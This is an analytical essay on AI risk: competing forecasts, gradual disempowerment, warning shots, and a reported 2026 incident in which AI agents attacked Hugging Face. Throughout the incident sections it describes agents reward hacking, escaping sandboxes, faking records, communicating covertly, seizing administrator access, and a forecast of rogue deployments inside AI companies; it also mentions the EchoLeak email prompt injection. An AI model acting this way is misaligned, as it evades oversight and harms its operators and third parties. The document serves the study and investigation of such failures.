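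Thompson explains that self-improvement would undermine the comparison with earlier technologies, because cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets. *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical work and that test scores can exaggerate its usefulness, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate AI's likely impact. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* adds that the profit motive and the rivalry between the United States and China will weaken the obstacles they rely on.

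The Hugging Face attack is fairly direct evidence against the distinction between capability and power, because OpenAI's agents were capable enough to take access that no institution had given them. It is better evidence for resilience, since Hugging Face shut the agents out within days. But OpenAI, which is also an institution, had missed its own chance to stop them in June.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in charge. *AI is Not Normal Technology* summarises them as expecting a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. But if Bainbridge was right that people supervise reliable machines badly, the correction rate could fall even if no AI system ever resisted human control.

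On the normal-technology view, the correction rate near human level should stay about where it is, or rise as institutions gain experience. It would count against this view if organisations regularly gave AI agents wide authority before the agents had proved reliable. It would count more heavily if agents kept gaining access that nobody had given them and ordinary audits missed it.

### Many limited services

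In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler questions whether very advanced AI needs to be an agent. He imagines a growing range of AI services, each of which does a bounded job with a limited budget and then stops. One service might design a circuit while another tests the design. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, including AI research, without any of them having a long-term aim. AI could still improve AI very quickly, but through many separate tools directed by people instead of one system that rewrites itself.

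If Drexler is right, few systems may have a reason to resist correction. A translation service that has finished a document loses nothing when someone switches it off. People could also use services that had no part in the work to check it. The correction rate should therefore stay high even when services far exceed human ability at their own jobs, and reaching human level would have no special importance.

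The market has so far favored general agents over bounded services. A customer would usually rather pay for one agent that does a whole job than pass the work between twenty services. This doesn't refute Drexler, whose main claim is about what people can and should build. A government could still require bounded services for electricity grids, for example, and accept that they are less convenient.

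A more damaging reply is that services can cause accidents when they interact. The bank's three patching agents were bounded services that could together cause an outage. The seller agents in the experiments by Huang and colleagues were also bounded services, and together they kept prices high, though the harm there fell on customers. An economy of AI services would have far more connections than either example, many of them too fast for anyone to watch. Drexler's design might thus replace the treacherous turn with a larger number of system accidents. That would still be unsafe, though most people would consider it a good exchange because system accidents are less likely to be permanent.

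On paper, OpenAI's July test looked rather like Drexler's design, since each agent had one bounded task and was supposed to work alone. Yet hundreds of them worked together. Drexler could fairly answer that most of these agents were copies of one general and very persistent model, not the narrow and varied services he had in mind. Separately built services, each with narrow training and a fixed budget, would be much stronger evidence against him if they began to work together towards a goal nobody had given them.

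### Harm that accumulates

A slow transition has dangers that would not have time to develop in a fast one. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* points out that AI would bring large economic and social changes well before any system could threaten human survival. Its author still thinks a slow transition is more likely to end well.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that changes of this kind could themselves end in an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative one, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption weaken a society over many years. Eventually a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from.

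*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) likewise divides systemic risks into decisive and accumulative ones. The accumulative risks include mass unemployment, the concentration of power, and growing dependence on AI for thinking that people used to do themselves. No single AI system has to behave badly for any of these to happen.

Harm can build up this way on a city's roads. If the city repairs 100 potholes a month and 90 new ones appear, the roads stay in good condition. If 110 appear, the city falls behind by ten a month, or 120 a year. The city crosses a threshold when damage overtakes repair, and that threshold doesn't depend on how bad any one pothole is. Similarly, the danger from AI might depend on the total rate of disruption and how fast institutions can respond, not on whether a particular model has reached human level. The final collapse in Kasirzadeh's account could still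 be sudden.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and four co-authors, gives a reason why nobody might do the repairs. It argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, the people in charge have less reason to listen to everyone else. Each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it. The effects can reinforce one another, for example when companies that have replaced their workers lobby for rules that help them replace more. People could eventually lose most of their influence without any AI system having seized power.

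Harm like this fits the broad definition of an accident because no one intends it, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call its causes structural. The correction rate can miss such harm because it covers only what people count as failures. Suppose a government uses AI to assess benefit claims, and officials catch and reverse 99% of its mistakes. In twenty years there may still be no official left who could run the system without AI, and the correction rate would not reflect that loss because nobody had counted it as a failure. Kulveit and colleagues would expect the correction rate to look good when AI is near human level, even as people's ability to change direction declined.

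People who expect a sharp rise can reply that slow erosion matters little if systems go far beyond human ability within a few years, because there won't be time for it. But slow erosion can also make it easier for a system to take control, since society would already depend on AI for its electricity, army and news.

More optimistic critics say that people could use their own AI assistants to notice the drift and organise against it. This seems partly right, but noticing a problem isn't enough when everyone who acts on it loses money, as the history of overfishing suggests. The argument made by Kulveit and colleagues would be weaker if ordinary people in the countries that automated most kept their incomes and could still get unpopular automated decisions reversed. That evidence may take decades to arrive, which is a problem because their main warning is that people will act too late.

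### What the two sides disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied how people argue about AI risk in the transcripts of 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers. They used three AI models to break each argument about AI into its premises, and found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions on existential risk. They then compared the optimistic arguments with the pessimistic ones, over 9,000 pairs in all, to find the premises on which each pair conflicted. A root disagreement is one that would remain even if the others were settled.

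| Kind of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | AI assistants will block manipulation by other AI systems | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | No complex software has stayed free of bugs indefinitely | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Human extinction would be unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

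The speakers talked about facts more than anything else, but disagreed about them only half as often as one would expect from that share. They disagreed much more often about what will happen and what causes what, and fairly little about values. Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project, which brought opposing experts together for months, reached the same conclusion and produced little agreement.

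These percentages describe the guests of one podcast, and AI models did the classifying. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but their check did not cover the comparison of pairs.

One of the pairs closely matches the dispute about a sharp rise. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that capable systems will arrive gradually and that people will develop countermeasures as they always have. He expects a personal AI assistant to block manipulative messages as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Roman Yampolskiy thinks that permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more. Koçak and colleagues trace their dispute to three root disagreements: whether abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether a large number of well-behaved AI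 systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to irreversible harm.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about pace, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on it being gradual. New models will partly settle that question as they come out. It is harder to settle whether people could recover from a failure, because the failures that matter most are too dangerous to test. Both sides accept that the Hugging Face attack happened and that people recovered from it, but they can still disagree about whether people would recover from an attack by much stronger agents that were trying to do damage.

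A developer could test part of this by planting known failures in the work of each new model and recording what share its overseers catch. A decline of a few percentage points with each generation would support Christiano, and a steady rate would support Narayanan and Kapoor. A fall from 90% to 20% between one model and the next would be the best evidence so far for a sharp rise. The planted failures would have to be hard to tell from real ones, or a model that recognised them could control the result. The test would also miss gradual disempowerment, because it involves no particular failure to plant.

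## Whether early accidents give warning of later ones

A warning shot is a limited accident that reveals a danger early enough to prevent a worse one. People who expect risk to rise gradually usually count on several warning shots, while those who expect a sharp rise doubt that any will come before the worst failures. Most lessons so far have come from accidents, but planting failures to see how many the overseers catch would give warning without anyone getting hurt.

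### Three conditions

An accident works as a warning only if it is visible, it shares a cause with the later danger, and people act on that cause instead of the symptom. For example, replacing a blown fuse brings the lights back but doesn't repair the faulty wiring that blew it.

The stuck-valve incident at Davis-Besse closely met the second condition but did not meet the third, because the reactor's builder did not change its instructions to operators before the accident at Three Mile Island.

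Suppose that an early accident has an 80% chance of being visible, a 50% chance of sharing a cause with the later danger, and a 50% chance of leading people to act on that cause. It then has a 20% chance of working as a warning. If five such accidents are independent, the chance that at least one works is 67%. But they may not be independent. If there is a 50% chance that all five share a cause with the later danger and a 50% chance that none do, the chance that at least one works falls to 46%, and no number of accidents can raise it above 50%.

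### The sordid stumble

Ben Goertzel holds that a system would find good values easier to learn than to fake. If so, a system with bad values will reveal them through clumsy misbehaviour before it is skilled enough to hide them, an idea known as the "sordid stumble". The treacherous turn, by contrast, implies that the most dangerous systems will look safe until they act.

The two views differ mainly over how long AI systems will have a reason to deceive people before they are good at it, and how obvious their misbehaviour will be during that stage. If the stage lasts two years and developers release a model every two months, a dozen models will come out during it. If it lasts a week, it could easily fall between two tests.

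There might also be no such stage. Suppose a system's goal is to make people smile. While it is weak, the best way to do that is to please them, so it does this sincerely and doesn't pursue drastic plans it couldn't carry out. Once it can carry one out, its behaviour changes, although it never lied. But such a system would probably try smaller shortcuts first, such as persuading people to fake their smiles, and those would be warnings too.

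### Dismissing accidents as malfunctions

A more pessimistic argument is that weak systems will misbehave without alarming anyone, because people will see their failures as ordinary faults, like a self-driving car's crash or an image classifier's racial bias. By the time systems could do something frightening, they would be clever enough to wait for a good opportunity, so there would be no intermediate failures to serve as a warning.

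The events of 2026 partly support this. In May METR published a review of agents used inside four large AI companies. The review documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some had escaped from sandboxes, faked results or tried to hide what they had done. The agents that attacked Hugging Face two months later did much the same things on a larger scale.

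The stumble came first, as Goertzel would expect, but it didn't prevent the attack. OpenAI's staff saw their agents' activity in June and took it for the normal effects of a hacking test, the kind of dismissal the pessimists predict. But the pessimists were wrong that nothing would happen between the trivial failures and the well-hidden ones. The July attack was serious and badly concealed, and OpenAI itself calls it a warning shot.

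### Cotra's assessment

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the attack, published her personal view in the week their report came out. She called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

Cotra was struck by how much had changed in six months. Until then, in a typical publicly known case of reward hacking, one agent edited a test or found the answer file. In July more than a thousand agents worked on projects that outlasted any single agent's run, and some gave up their own chance of success to try an experiment for the others. Cotra had expected to find a few escaped agents leaving each other notes, but she and her colleagues found several separate communication channels, including at least two on the open internet.

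Cotra thinks that another jump of this size could lead agents to set up a rogue deployment, in which they keep themselves running inside an AI company without its knowledge. She wrote that, compared with earlier reward hacks, the July attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The agents mostly tried to fool a scoring program, but she thinks they could easily have tried to fool people instead. Later agents may try to fool people, and companies may hide the problems they find, so the next warning may be much less clear.

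After readers asked how a takeover could happen so soon, Cotra expanded the post on 30 August. She expects agents to be *able* to set up a rogue deployment within about six months, which is a much weaker claim than saying they will take over in that time. A takeover would happen in stages after that, as the hidden agents recruited newer models and weakened the company's monitoring, while the company handed them more and more of its work. Governments and armed forces might eventually depend on the same systems. The six months run until the end of February 2027, so the forecast is still open.

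#### Objections to it

One commenter listed possible means of takeover, including advanced nanotechnology, a sudden robot coup and biological weapons, and pointed out that most would not be available within six months. Cotra's clarification largely resolves this objection, because the first stage requires only computer access.

Another commenter doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description, since the agents may just have been trying very hard to finish a task, and sending messages and hiding information happened to help. This objection is more serious, because an agent whose only goal is to pass a test has no reason to stay hidden in a company's computers after the test. But it doesn't easily explain why some agents sacrificed their own results to help others.

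Other readers asked why OpenAI had not run the test on machines with no connection to anything else. That would probably have prevented the attack, but companies sell agents to do work that requires a connection, so isolation is not a general solution.

Cotra's "halfway" is an impression, since nobody has a way to measure the distance to a takeover. The remaining steps may also be harder than those the agents have already taken. Staying hidden for months from people who are looking is much harder than exploiting a system that nobody is watching properly. On the other hand, Platformer notes that agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters between 13 and 19 July. This makes the first stage of Cotra's story less far-fetched, although those agents set off the alert that exposed the affair. The outside investigation did not cover this access, so little is publicly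 known about what the agents did in the cluster.

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI "close to zero", according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). The magazine adds that this is his personal judgement, not a measured rate. Delangue also runs a business that depends on people sharing AI models freely. Cotra's estimate is a personal judgement too, though she had read the agents' records in detail.

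Agents have been caught misbehaving again since July. OpenAI has disclosed an escape in September and a near miss in November, among other incidents. These show that many failures are still visible, but not how many went unnoticed. Cotra's fear would look better founded if an audit found agents that had been hiding for months, and less so if thorough outside audits kept finding only clumsy attempts.

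### What changed after July

Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that once OpenAI knew what had happened, it quickly stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. The company then reviewed each project before letting it resume. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold, while staff ran smaller ones to check the models' behaviour and test the safeguards.

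OpenAI also isolated untrusted code more strictly, reduced standing privileges (access that an account holds permanently) and removed shared services that might be vulnerable, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI began to rewrite its main document on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI says meeting the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

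These measures did not prevent the escape of 20 September, when a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI announced a second pause hours after disclosing a different set of incidents, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites over the summer. In one case they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

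During the second pause, which lasted 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped sandboxes, reached the live internet and communicated across isolation boundaries. Two months after the Hugging Face attack, agents could still do what had made it possible, though this time OpenAI had asked them to. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October without internet access. It says the agents found no route they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

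Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported flaws they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had not verified the fixes, and that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

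Governments have done less. President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but Condon reports that he also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In late September American technology executives signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors but cannot be enforced. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*, American regulators are unlikely to intervene. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for a slowdown, while those of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. California's lawsuit has more force than the accord or the UN panel's brief on the attack, because a court can compel OpenAI to produce evidence, though that may take years.

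### Symptoms and causes

Whether these responses address causes depends on the type of later danger. The table covers two types, another system accident and an agent that deliberately evades control.

| Response | For another system accident | For an agent that evades control |
|---|---|---|
| Removing shared services and internet access | Acts on a cause | Acts on a symptom |
| Wider monitoring | Limits the harm | Limits the harm while the agent is bad at hiding |
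| Pausing training | Gains time | Gains time |
| Changing what training rewards | Acts on one cause | Acts on the main cause |
| Telling affected organisations | Makes accidents visible | Makes accidents visible |
| White House accord | Depends on the auditors | Depends on the auditors |

The shared package store was a cause of the July attack, because the agents could not have worked together without it. Removing such services makes a repeat less likely, whatever a model's aims, but it would not change an agent's willingness to break out by another route. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

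OpenAI seems to accept this in principle. In its August account, it traced the attack to four patterns in the models' behaviour: reward hacking, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. None of these concerns how well the company had contained the models. Its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra and its search for the source of November's near miss in training also fit this view.

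But most of the changes that outsiders can check concern security. In *The Defender's Window*, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, concludes that the company had underestimated its models' hacking ability. That is only half of the cause, because the agents also had to be willing to use that ability. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Zvi (2026) credits OpenAI's own report with some good practical steps on training and supervision, but he was disappointed by how little it contained about the company's decision-making, safety culture and approach to alignment.

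There is a reasonable case for putting containment first. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training, so isolation has to hold even if that training will eventually work. But if a company treats a strong sandbox as a reason to stop investigating why its models keep trying to escape, fewer escapes would look like better behaviour, and there would be fewer warnings even though their cause remained.

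### What an investigation needs

People can't act on the cause of an incident until they find it. METR has called on AI companies to log serious incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, the investigation of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR wants to know more about the misbehaviour, including whether the agents colluded and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. It also wants to know what caused the misbehaviour, including whether particular training runs had reinforced it, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work.

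Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without some of that data and see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

The August inquiry fell well short of this. Its scope was limited, and Wijk and colleagues could not run the main research model involved in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. So they could say a good deal about what the agents did and how they reasoned, but very little about why training had produced agents like these.

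#### A framework for agents

A year earlier, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposed a way to investigate such incidents. It divides their causes into system factors, which come from how developers trained and built the agent; contextual factors, which come from its task, tools and information; and cognitive errors, which are visible flaws in how it observes, understands, decides or acts. The term "cognitive error" does not imply that the agent has a humanlike mind. In the July attack, rewards for breaking through obstacles were a system factor, the impossible tasks were a contextual factor, and the agents' false belief about the scorer was a cognitive error.

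Testing such explanations requires activity logs, documentation of the system and details of its tools. One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that would have let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The researchers could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a user's request, or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Only the logs and the model's written reasoning could help settle this. The first problem calls for a better way to separate trusted from untrusted text, while the second calls for changing which instructions the model follows.

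Public databases of AI incidents rarely contain such records, because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions. Companies may not keep the records for long. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stored users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its policies. OpenAI took months to discover two of the incidents it later rated critical, and by then any records kept for only 30 days would have been gone.

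#### The comparison with aviation

Aviation investigators look beyond the person who made the last mistake. Ezell and colleagues describe the industry's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, unsafe supervision, and the influence of the organisation. Under this system, the July break-ins were unsafe acts, and the impossible tasks and the shared store were conditions that led to them. Letting the test continue after the June alert was unsafe supervision. The organisation's influence would cover whatever kept the responders' knowledge from reaching the leaders.

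This exposes a weakness in the framework for agents. Its three groups cover the agent and its surroundings, but an on-call engineer who sees an alert and lets the test run does not clearly fit into any of them. An investigator who used only those groups might blame the machine and overlook the management, the reverse of the mistake made by Three Mile Island's builders.

Some readers of the August report wanted an equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates American air crashes. OpenAI could choose which week of events the report covered and delete passages from its findings, while airlines have no such control over the board's investigations.

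AI investigators have an advantage over air crash investigators because a developer can run the same model many times in the same situation, changing one thing at a time. They lose that advantage if the company makes the model unavailable. Some of the July agents had also faked parts of their own records, a problem that air crash investigators seldom face. One of the investigators, quoted by The Code, said that understanding such incidents is difficult and will probably get harder.

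Investigations also depend on employees who are willing to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak's job included coordinating with METR, and he says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says it accused her of opening an executive's email, which she had been given access to for recruiting.

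OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising concerns. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what they have described. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But even if OpenAI is, an employee who notices something odd in an agent's records may now hesitate to tell an outside investigator.

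The three researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let independent assessors work inside the company. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising the contracts. By 19 November, Zvi was referring in *AI #195* to OpenAI's "somewhat embedded evaluators". These evaluators will be much more useful after the next accident if they can run the model responsible and examine how OpenAI trained it.
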